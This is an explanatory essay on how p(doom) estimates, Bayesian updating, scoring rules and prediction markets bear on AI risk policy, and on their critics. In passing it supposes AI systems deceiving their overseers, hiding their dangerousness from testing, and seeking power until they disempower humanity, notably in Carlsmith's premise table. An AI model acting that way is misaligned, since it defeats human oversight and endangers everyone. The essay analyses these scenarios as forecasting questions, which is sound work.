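# Prediction markets and Bayesian reasoning as a guide to decisions about AI risk, and their critics

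## Credences, Bayesian updating and prediction markets

Many people who work on artificial intelligence estimate the chance that it will cause human extinction. Some of them, along with some forecasters and economists, think these estimates should guide decisions. They argue that if the chance of extinction from AI this century is 10%, legislators should write different laws, governments and foundations should spend their money differently, and some people should change careers. Critics reply that the estimates are guesses, that no government could use them to justify a costly law, or that a single percentage leaves out most of what a decision-maker needs to know.

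Expected value is the usual way to turn probabilities into decisions. A decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the products, and chooses the action with the highest total. Small probabilities of enormous losses can weigh heavily in this sum. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor grant in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a few decades would make the issue a top priority for society. However, they reject the existing estimates and deny that anyone has good grounds for the 10% figure.

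The argument reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", as quoted by Fortune (2026).

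People in the field use p(doom), short for "probability of doom", to mean a person's credence, or degree of belief, that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. There is no agreed definition beyond that. Axios listed Hubinger's figure alongside a 10% to 20% chance of extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate in physics, and a 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger's figure covers only the next ten years, while Amodei's covers an outcome that might not kill everyone. Some statements are conditional. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control *if* developers build superintelligence without better alignment. Someone who gives disaster a 50% chance if superintelligence arrives, and gives its arrival a 60% chance, has an overall figure of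 30% by that route. Forecasting studies try to standardize the wording. The main ones define an "AI catastrophe" as an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and treat extinction as a separate question.

### Frequency and credence

The word "probability" has at least two meanings, and much of the quarrel over p(doom) comes from sliding between them.

In one sense, a probability is a frequency, the share of cases in which something happens. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the standard example in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, an urn that holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones. The probability of drawing white is 40%, and a doubter can check this by drawing a hundred balls and counting. Insurers do much the same when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the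 set of past cases from which the frequency comes.

Choosing the reference class is difficult because one person belongs to many. *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a man's chance of living to 80. He is a male, a non-smoker, and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the share who reach 80 presumably differs between these classes. One-off events are even harder to handle. A coin tossed exactly once comes up heads either 0% or 100% of the time, whether or not it is fair. The mathematician Richard von Mises concluded that "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to one person. On his view, "the probability of extinction from AI" could have no meaning either.

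The other sense is credence, which is how strongly a person believes a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Philosophers have long tied it to betting. Your credence in a claim is 0.3 if you would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Your credence depends on the price you consider fair, whether or not you place the bet. This distinction helps with awkward cases, such as the man who bet during the British solar eclipse of August 1999 that the world would end, for a payout of a million pounds.

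Philosophers use the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, to argue that rational credences must obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives Smith a 10% chance of winning a nomination and Jones 10%, but gives "Smith or Jones" only 15%. A bettor can sell her a ticket on each candidate for 10 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if that candidate wins, and buy from her for 15 cents a ticket that pays $1 if either wins. The payouts cancel, so she loses 5 cents whoever is nominated. The argument doesn't determine which credences to start from. One person can give extinction from AI a 90% chance and another 0.01% without either being open to a Dutch book.

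Hubinger's 10% is a credence. Axios observes that inside a lab the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Aircraft risk, however, can be estimated from records of flights and crashes.

### Updating on evidence

A credence is supposed to move when evidence comes in. The credence before the evidence is the prior, the one after it the posterior, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the move. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 5% means 5 chances for and 95 against, which is odds of 1 to 19. In the wording of Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, "the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds". The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability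 of seeing it if the claim is false:

P(claim | evidence) / P(not claim | evidence) = [P(claim) / P(not claim)] × [P(evidence | claim) / P(evidence | not claim)]

The vertical bar means "given". The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of a claim given some evidence is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the evidence. Dividing this expression for the claim by the same expression for its negation cancels the probability of the evidence.

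Suppose someone's prior for extinction from AI is 5%. She learns that an AI system has deceived its overseers, which she judges three times as likely if AI is on course to cause extinction as if it is not. Her odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, or about 14%. A second piece of evidence of the same strength, independent of the first, would raise them to 9:19, or about 32%. A second newspaper story about the same incident should not change her estimate, since she would expect to read it whether or not AI is on course to cause extinction.

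If someone else starts at 0.5%, or 1 to 199, the same evidence moves him to 3 to 199, about 1.5%. Both have updated correctly, but their estimates are still far apart. She would need three such pieces of evidence to pass 50%, and he would need five. The theorem also doesn't supply the "three times likelier" figure. For a medical test, that ratio comes from records of patients with and without the disease, but for extinction it is another judgment by the person doing the calculation.

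### Grading a forecast

If coherent people can hold such different credences, telling the good ones from the bad requires an external test. Forecasts of ordinary events can be tested against the outcomes.

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is calibrated at 20% if about 20% of the events to which she gave that probability happened. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so it cannot be judged from a single one. A forecaster can be calibrated without being skilled. In a town where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts do not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

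A scoring rule grades each forecast once the outcome is known. Over many forecasts, forecasters score better by being well calibrated and by making bold forecasts that turn out to be right. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if the event does not happen and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and scores closer to zero are better. The same 20% forecast scores ln 0.8, about −0.22, if the event does not happen and ln 0.2, about −1.61, if it does.

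Both rules are "proper", meaning a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. Someone whose credence is 20% expects a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16 if she reports it. If she reports 10% or 30% instead, she expects 0.17.

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat rare events differently. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who said 0% would get a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later success could offset. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the forecasting site Metaculus adopted the logarithmic rule because of this severity.

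### From a price to a probability

A prediction market also pays people for good forecasts, but through trade. Its basic contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 30 cents, observers read the price as a 30% probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), a thesis, describes the practice on the exchanges Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, and uses prices from such markets as its best approximation to the unknown true probabilities.

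Reading the price as a probability relies on traders' incentive to correct a wrong price. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% values the contract at 40 cents. If she buys at 30 and is right about the chance, she makes 10 cents per contract on average. A trader who thinks the chance is 20% instead pays 70 cents for a "No" contract that he values at 80. Her purchases push the price up and his push it down. If the price is too low and enough people with money know it, they profit by buying until it is no longer too low.

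The economist Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, complained that researchers had assumed without proof that the price equals what traders believe. He imagined traders who care only about expected winnings and therefore stake their whole budget whenever they disagree with the price. If their budgets are unrelated to their beliefs, a price of 30 cents shows little more than that 30% of traders put the chance above 30%. The average belief across all traders could be anywhere from about 9% to about 51%. It would be near 51% if those 30% were certain of the event and everyone else were just under the price, and near 9% if those 30% were just above the price and everyone else thought the event impossible.

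Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that real traders seldom bet everything. In their basic model, a trader with wealth y and credence q, facing a price π, buys y(q − π) / [π(1 − π)] contracts, or sells if the result is negative. With $1,000 and a credence of 40% against a price of 30 cents, she buys about 476 contracts for some $143. Purchases and sales balance when the price equals the traders' average credence, weighted by wealth if rich and poor traders disagree. A market with one trader who has $9,000 and believes 10% and another who has $1,000 and believes 60% would settle at 15 cents, although their unweighted average is 35%. When they tried other attitudes to risk, with beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the price typically stayed within about a point of the average.

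That seems a fair answer to Manski for elections and sports. It is weaker for small probabilities, because the gap in these simulations was widest for prices near $0 and $1. Manski's range is narrower there in percentage points, but at a price of 1 cent it still runs from 0.01% to just under 2%, a factor of almost 200.

*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a study of contracts on economic statistics, lists the conditions that would make price and probability strictly equal: traders indifferent to risk who share the same priors, competition, no fees, and enough money in the market. Actual prices also reflect fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and outdated quotes. Manski suggested that it might be better to ask well-informed people for their probabilities, and to pay them by a proper scoring rule if incentives were a concern.

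### Where the numbers come from, and who disputes them

A probability of extinction from AI can therefore come from one person, a panel or a market, and an objection to one of these may not apply to another. Hubinger's 10% is one person's credence. He chose the wording and can decide whether to give his reasons. A panel answers a fixed question, and its organizers usually report the median. The best-known example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022. Pooling evens out individual quirks, but it cannot remove an error that most members share, and the result depends heavily on whom the organizers invited. A market price comes from whoever chooses to trade, in proportion to the money they put in. Traders who are wrong lose money, which discourages idle opinions, but only if the contract can pay out, and soon enough for traders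 to care. The objection that a contract on extinction could never pay its winners therefore applies to markets but not to the XPT.

Alexander has persistently defended putting probabilities on unrepeatable events, including extinction from AI. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research on forecasting gave rise to the term "superforecaster" for people with top records on short-term questions, helped organize the XPT. The economist Robin Hanson proposes futarchy, in which markets would forecast a measure of welfare under each policy and the government would adopt the policy with the better forecast. Among the critics, Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI risk as an academic exercise but reject them as a basis for public policy. Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who follow the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, refuse to put a number on such beliefs at all. Jeffrey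 Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argue more narrowly that two forecasts with the same probability can call for different policies, depending on how much evidence supports each.

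## The case for putting a probability on AI catastrophe

*Understanding Subjective Probabilities*, an online introduction for sceptics, gives the usual retort to a figure like Hubinger's 10% as "You just made that number up!" Scott Alexander answers it in his 2024 essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, starting with a case where nobody makes that complaint. Space agencies hire experts to find out whether people can land on Mars by 2050. The experts find fatal flaws in the planned rockets and report that a landing is "very unlikely". Their report is obviously useful, even though they have no frequency of Mars landings to go on.

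It would help the agencies to know how unlikely the event is, because some would act differently at 5% than at 25%, and "unlikely" covers both. "Very unlikely" is also imprecise, since it describes both reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. Alexander thinks the team leader should give a percentage, since the alternative is to invent ever finer adverbs and hope that everyone ranks them the same way.

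Vague words can also lead to bad decisions. In an older essay, *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"*, Alexander recalls a discussion in a psychiatric hospital about whether to detain a man who had made possibly suicidal remarks. A fellow student argued that any chance of the man shooting himself was reason enough. Alexander pointed out that there was also some chance of the student shooting himself. Arguing for a law on the grounds that "we can't rule out that AI will kill everyone" has the same defect, because the claim is equally true whether the probability is one in ten or one in a billion.

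Alexander answers the objection that a percentage claims more precision than anyone has by saying that people who often use probabilities tend to be well calibrated, although researchers can check this only on questions that get an answer. He also says that people arrive at a probability by reasoning, whether for hundreds of hours or two seconds, and don't use it as a substitute for reasoning. He compares mentioning that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of a global AI catastrophe at 20% to mentioning that climatologists believe in global warming. From Bengio's estimate, a listener learns that a well-informed person found certain arguments convincing, and can then read those arguments.

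The comparison with climatology makes p(doom) look more authoritative than it is, because climatologists largely agree. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes AI experts as split between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Anyone who hears Bengio's number can answer with a much lower one from an equally distinguished researcher, so citing experts settles little and both people have to go back to the arguments.

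Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about Mars, and hold both more lightly than tomorrow's weather forecast. He still thinks a number is the best way to state a lightly held opinion. Some of the people who work with p(doom) also treat it as tentative. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concedes that there is no standard method for calculating it, and *The Economics of p(doom)* uses rough guesses "vaguely linked" to what experts have said and makes no predictions from them. But *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records two speakers who argue that doom scenarios rely on unknown mechanisms, or ascribe intentions to systems that cannot have any, and that nobody can validly give them a probability. Someone who calls a scenario speculative, though, usually wants the audience to worry about it less, which is already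 a judgement about how likely it is.

### What the coherence arguments prove

The reasons so far support expressing risk in numbers. Bayesians give two main arguments that these numbers should also obey the laws of probability.

The Dutch book argument is the older one. The bets on Smith and Jones enforced the rule for adding probabilities. Estimates of AI risk mostly multiply them, which takes a slightly more elaborate set of bets. Suppose Anna gives a 50% chance that companies will build AI systems able to make and carry out their own plans. If they do, she gives a 40% chance that the systems will cause $1 trillion of damage. She should therefore give 20% to both happening, but she says 30%. A bettor makes three trades at her prices:

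- He sells her, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if companies build the systems and the damage follows.
- He buys from her, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the damage follows, with his money back if companies never build the systems.
- He buys from her, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays 40 cents if companies build the systems.

Anna starts 30 cents ahead. If the damage happens, she collects $1 on the first ticket, pays $1 on the second and pays 40 cents on the third. If companies build the systems and the damage doesn't happen, she pays 40 cents on the third ticket. If companies never build them, she refunds 40 cents on the second. In every case she pays out a net 40 cents, so she loses 10 cents overall.

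The argument assumes that Anna will buy or sell at her stated prices, in any combination the bettor likes, but she could decline to bet. As with Smith and Jones, the argument also lets her start from any probabilities that are consistent with one another.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave an argument for using probabilities that doesn't involve a bookmaker. He considered a person choosing between acts whose results depend on uncertain events. She must rank all acts consistently, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. If two acts have the same result whenever it rains, her choice between them must depend only on what happens when it stays dry. The value she places on a prize must not depend on which event delivers it. Savage proved that a person who meets these and a few more technical conditions chooses *as if* she had a single set of probabilities and a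 scale of values, and always took the act with the highest expected value.

We can then infer her probabilities from her choices. Suppose she can choose between winning $100 if it rains tomorrow and winning $100 if she draws a white ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she has no preference when 30 of the balls are white, her credence in rain is 30%. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), risk analysts make similar comparisons with coins and dice, and often use subjective probabilities because frequencies cannot express what an assessor doesn't know.

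Extinction breaks one of Savage's conditions. A prize of $100 is worth nothing to someone who is dead, so she would take the urn ticket even if she thought extinction nearly certain, and her choices between the tickets no longer reveal her credence. She can still ask herself which event seems likelier, but that relies on introspection, which the theorem does not cover.

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a critical essay, questions why anyone should care about coherence when we want reasoners to be well calibrated and to make progress towards the truth. Coherence guarantees neither. A coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated even when she is badly wrong. Nobody is perfectly coherent, and someone who is nearly coherent can still lose to a Dutch book, so the coherence theorems don't show that getting closer to the ideal improves a person's beliefs.

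### Karnofsky's Bayesian mindset

The practical case therefore has to rest on something else, and in *Bayesian Mindset* Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues from the benefits of making a habit of assigning probabilities. He recommends turning an opinion into a prediction about something observable, giving that a probability, and putting a value on the outcome. For example, he thinks there is a 1% chance that he would use a $10 travel insurance policy to recover a $500 airfare, so the policy is worth $5 to him and he shouldn't buy it.

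When he has no data, he imagines a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. If the event is fully self-driving cars going on sale by 2030, he would not pay $80 for the ticket or sell it for $20. His credence is therefore between 20% and 80%, so he starts at 50% and refines that estimate through research.

For Karnofsky, the main attraction of stating probabilities is that it separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. He quotes a debate in the US House of Representatives over a spending bill, in which one side talks about suffering families and the other about the wages of future generations. Listeners can't tell whether the two sides expect different consequences or care about different people. Similarly, two legislators who are split over a costly AI safety law may disagree about the chance of catastrophe, or about how much economic growth they would give up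 to reduce it. They could find out which by each stating the probability they assign to catastrophe.

Karnofsky acknowledges a large gap between the theorems and the practice, and a thin track record. He also warns about "modesty probabilities", where someone finds an event almost impossible but says 1% or 10% "just because who knows". This seems a serious problem for p(doom) in particular. Someone who multiplies eight billion lives by a 1% chosen only out of modesty will get 80 million expected deaths, the same figure she would get if she had good reasons for the 1%.

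Defenders also reply that people who refuse to name a probability still rely on one. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, remarks that "our actions will often express 'bets'" about the future even when we make no forecasts. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, a response to Karnofsky, discusses a version of this argument from a writer named Arden. Arden argues that we have to set priorities anyway and will do so by some fuzzy weighing of likelihood and stakes, so making the probabilities explicit puts "rational pressure" on our thinking.

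Inaction on AI risk implies a judgement about how likely catastrophe is. A government that passes no law on AI acts as if the risk is too small to justify one. However, it would act the same way at any probability too low to justify a law, or if it merely expected the law to fail. Decision-makers therefore need some view of the likelihood, but this argument gives them no reason to trust a particular figure.

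The response to Karnofsky adds that the coherence theorems apply only to people who already have a complete list of the ways the world could be. Someone who sits down at a poker table without knowing the rules, or even what a card game is, could assign probabilities to whatever they think might happen and choose the bet with the best expected value, but it would be wiser to ask what everyone is playing. Anyone who puts a probability on AI catastrophe has to assume that their own list is at least good enough, and Arden's argument will not persuade someone who thinks it isn't.

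### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy is a good example of a careful estimate. He asks how likely AI systems are to permanently seize power from humanity by 2070. He counts this as an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, even if nobody dies. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how power would help them. He breaks the scenario into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

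| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
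| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith settles on 80% because he expects planning to help with many tasks companies want done, but thinks collections of specialised tools might suffice instead. He goes no higher than 40% on the third premise partly because ordinary testing should expose many dangerous systems, unless they deliberately hide that they are dangerous. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control.

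Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%, and would add a percentage point or two for similar disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without saying which credences had changed. Raising each of the first five credences by at most 11 percentage points, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, brings the product to 10%. A reader who is certain of the first two premises and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers also gets about 10%.

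Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimate is very uncertain. His lowest and highest plausible inputs gave answers of about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate drifted between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also suspects that predictions this specific are usually wrong, and admits that most of his friends and colleagues already worry about AI. The 5% figure summarizes his opinion on the day, so quoting it as a measurement misuses it. The table is more useful than the figure because someone who thinks 5% is absurd can point to the row they reject, which they could not do with Hubinger's 10%.

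### Does multiplying push the answer down?

Some of the people most worried about AI distrust this method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, calls its typical error the "multiple stage fallacy". His example, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is Nate Silver, who had listed six stages that Donald Trump would need to survive to win the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably judged the later stages by his original view of Trump, when he should have imagined how he would see Trump after the earlier stages.

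Yudkowsky's second complaint is that people forget other routes to the same result. His third is that they avoid extreme probabilities. Suppose an event needs ten steps, each 99% likely given the ones before, so that the event is about 90% likely. A cautious forecaster who puts each step at 90% would estimate about 35%.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made all three charges in 2026 against a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger had put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes it safe, a 70% chance that better methods work if that fails, a 60% chance that humanity sees the danger and shuts the systems down, and a 20% chance that the systems could not defeat humanity even if they were left running. Multiplying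 the chances that each of these does not happen, 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, gives 2.6%. Harms objects that this leaves out other paths, such as one rogue system among many safe ones, or people gradually losing control as competition forces them to hand more and more over to AI.

The blogger had anticipated some of this, saying that he already assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics would work Yudkowsky had attacked, similarly replied that his probabilities were conditional all along, and *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* reprints his reply. Carlsmith adds that an argument with few premises can hide steps that also need to go right. He reworked his own argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this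 is a weak check because he had grown used to thinking in six premises and had tried to make the versions agree.

The same method can also bias the answer upward. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that when a forecaster lists alternative routes to an event, a slightly generous figure for each adds up to a large total. Harms gives an example with this effect, though he uses it to mock vague guesses about single stages. If humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone finds 99% reasonable for any given year, the chance of extinction comes out at 63%. So it matters whether the forecaster treats disaster or survival as the outcome that requires many steps. Splitting the question up is still better than guessing at the whole, provided the forecaster tries it both ways and worries if the answers differ.

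Harms also calls "We might stop, therefore my P(doom) is low" a bad argument, an objection that seems to me hard to answer for anyone who wants to use these figures in policy. The 2.6% estimate is low partly because the blogger expects humanity to shut down dangerous systems. Without that stage, the estimate is about 6.5%, which is the more relevant number for a government deciding whether to prepare for a shutdown.

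### Total ignorance and the problem of priors

Alexander argues that if you had literally no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world, your probability should be 50%, a claim most readers resist. He leads up to it with three cases in which the chance of heads is 50%: a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose outcomes someone has sorted into two bins and arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". For Alexander, a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not necessarily how much the speaker knows.

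Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani devoted an episode of their podcast Increments, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024), to Alexander's essay. They call it "insane" for 50% to mean both "equally likely" and "I have no effing idea", and argue that using it for both cripples communication, though they say they are not defending the frequency view. Alexander's essay already contains a reply. He would answer "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism or whether drinking monkey blood does, although dozens of good studies support the first answer and none support the second, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence he has can ask.

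Both sides have a point. Suppose you know that one coin is fair, and you think every possible bias of a second coin is equally likely. You would give heads a 50% chance on the first toss of either coin. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, you would still give 50% for the fair coin, but Bayes' theorem raises the chance of heads on the second to 11 in 12, or about 92%. Alexander is right that the difference between the coins doesn't matter for a single bet on the first toss. But it matters a great deal to someone who can wait for evidence before deciding, and she can't tell from the 50% alone which coin she has.

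The claim that zero knowledge implies a probability of 50% fails because the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. Equal shares give 50% if the options are "AI destroys the world" and "it doesn't", but 33% if they are "AI destroys the world", "AI transforms it for the better" and "AI changes little". Someone equally ignorant about each of Carlsmith's six premises would give each 50% and multiply them to get one in 64, or about 1.6%. Moreover, AI, a pandemic and a nuclear war can't each have a 50% chance of being the first thing to destroy the world, because only one can be first and the probabilities would add up to 150%.

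Alexander's third case avoids this trouble only because someone assigned the labels arbitrarily. You don't know which bin is "heads", so you have no reason to favour it, however many outcomes it holds. "AI destroys the world" is not an arbitrary label, so that symmetry no longer holds once you understand the sentence.

His defence of numbers doesn't depend on the claim, because he never uses it to reach an estimate. He says that people who balk at 50% do so because they know a good deal. Most technologies don't destroy the world, which suggests a low prior. But AI is presumably more dangerous than most technologies, so counting them won't give the answer either. The fate of other species after humans became more intelligent than they were suggests a much higher prior. Carlsmith finds that comparison suggestive but imperfect, since chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but don't control them,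 and chimpanzees didn't design humans, whereas humans design AI. Probability theory doesn't settle how much weight each comparison deserves.

Bayesians often answer that priors matter less as evidence accumulates. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* confirms this for simple problems: a reasoner who gives the truth any probability above zero will eventually converge on it, given endless data. There is no such stream of data about extinction, and people also disagree about what the existing evidence means. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks today's chatbots are friendly and takes this as a sign that ordinary training works. Harms disputes that they are so friendly, and thinks that when they do seem friendly, it is mostly because they are too weak to do real harm. On his view, they would look much the same whether or not their successors will be safe, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1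 and their apparent friendliness should hardly change anyone's credence.

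## The case for letting forecasters and prediction markets guide decisions

Harms and Bentham's Bulldog look at the same chatbots and draw opposite conclusions, and a legislator has no obvious way to tell whom to believe. Some forecasters and economists would instead ask many people, combine their answers, and reward those who turned out to be right. They think the combined forecast deserves more trust than any one person's opinion, and the record of such forecasts on elections, wars and interest rates gives this view a good deal of support.

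### Why pooling helps, and when it doesn't

Suppose 100 people estimate the chance that two countries will sign a treaty this year. Each is typically off by 20 percentage points, some too high and some too low, and their errors are independent. Averaging the estimates cancels most of the errors, so the average is typically off by 2 points, which is 20 divided by the square root of 100.

Mistakes that people share do not cancel. If σ is one person's typical error, N the number of people, and ρ the correlation between any two people's errors, the typical error of the average is

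σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

If the errors of 100 people have a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because many of them read the same misleading article, their average estimate is still off by about 10 points. Adding more people, even a million, would hardly reduce that error. Many of those who estimate the risk of extinction from AI know one another and have read the same essays, so a panel of 100 may provide far less information than 100 independent forecasters would.

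Shared information also makes forecasters' answers hard to combine. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin and flips it, and it lands heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so anyone who saw the flip should put the chance that it was drawn at 2/3. Now suppose two forecasters both report 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the pooled answer is also 2/3. If they saw different flips of the same coin, the odds double twice, to 4 to 1, and the pooled answer is 4/5. You can't tell from the two reports alone which answer is right.

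A plain average gives 2/3 in both cases. Averages of calibrated forecasts therefore tend to be too close to 50%, and statisticians often "extremize" them, or push them towards 0% or 100%. For AI risk, this could lower a panel's answer from 5% to 1%. The adjustment makes sense only if the panellists have different reasons for optimism. If they all rely on the fact that no technology has killed everyone so far, they share the same evidence, like forecasters who have all seen the same flip.

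### The record on ordinary events

The best-known test of pooled forecasts is a series of tournaments run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Competing research teams collected probabilities for international events, and IARPA graded them by the Brier score. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Its experiments showed that people forecast better in teams than alone. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and her colleagues also found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

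Chugg and Masrani, Alexander's critics, were less impressed by superforecasters in a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, a podcaster who thinks AI will probably cause a catastrophe. Chugg cited a review of the research that put superforecasters' advantage over experts at about 10%, which was not statistically significant, rather than the often-quoted 30%. He added that superforecasters typically get a Brier score of about 0.2, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to every question (lower scores are better). He took this to mean that they are right 60% to 65% of the time.

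The second point understates how accurate superforecasters are. A calibrated forecaster who gave the more likely outcome 72% every time would score 0.2. Superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, a set of questions for comparing AI systems with people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* A calibrated forecaster would have to give the more likely outcome about 91% each time to match that. However, scores depend on how hard the questions are, so neither figure measures general forecasting ability. Chugg's first point is stronger, because a legislator mostly wants to know whether superforecasters beat the experts she would otherwise consult.

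Real-money markets have a much larger record. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each topic and each length of time before the outcome, Le fitted the equation

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

If prices matched frequencies exactly, a would be 0 and the slope b would be 1. When a is small, a slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

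| Topic | 12–24 hours before | 1 week to 1 month before | Over 1 month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Prices for sport and finance are close to accurate a day before the outcome. Political prices on both Kalshi and Polymarket are too close to 50 cents at almost every time horizon. Going by the calibration slope alone, a political contract at 70 cents a week before the outcome corresponds to a probability of about 83%, and one at 10 cents when the outcome is more than a month away corresponds to about 2%. A legislator who read that 10-cent price as a 10% chance would overstate the risk more than fourfold.

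She could correct for this if she knew the slope for her kind of question, but about half of the variation between the slopes is statistical noise, and the last column combines everything from five weeks to several years. Le also left out trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so the study doesn't cover contracts at 1 or 2 cents, where many contracts on disasters would trade.

Some companies have used prediction markets to inform their decisions. Google tried them internally as early as 2005, and Ford tested a similar system. According to Banyan Hill's *The Future Is an Asset*, an investment newsletter, researchers found that such markets cut forecasting errors by up to 25% compared with the companies' experts. Employees often know that a product is running late before it appears in any official report, and a market gives them a reason to reveal it.

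### From a track record to a single question

In the 2024 debate, Shapira offered calibration as his main evidence that probabilities for one-off events mean something. He said that events priced at 70% on Manifold had happened about 68% of the time. Masrani replied that such records hold only for questions that resolve within a year or a few years. He also said that anyone can improve their calibration by answering easy questions, such as whether people will take flights at Christmas. He wanted to see the list of questions before being impressed.

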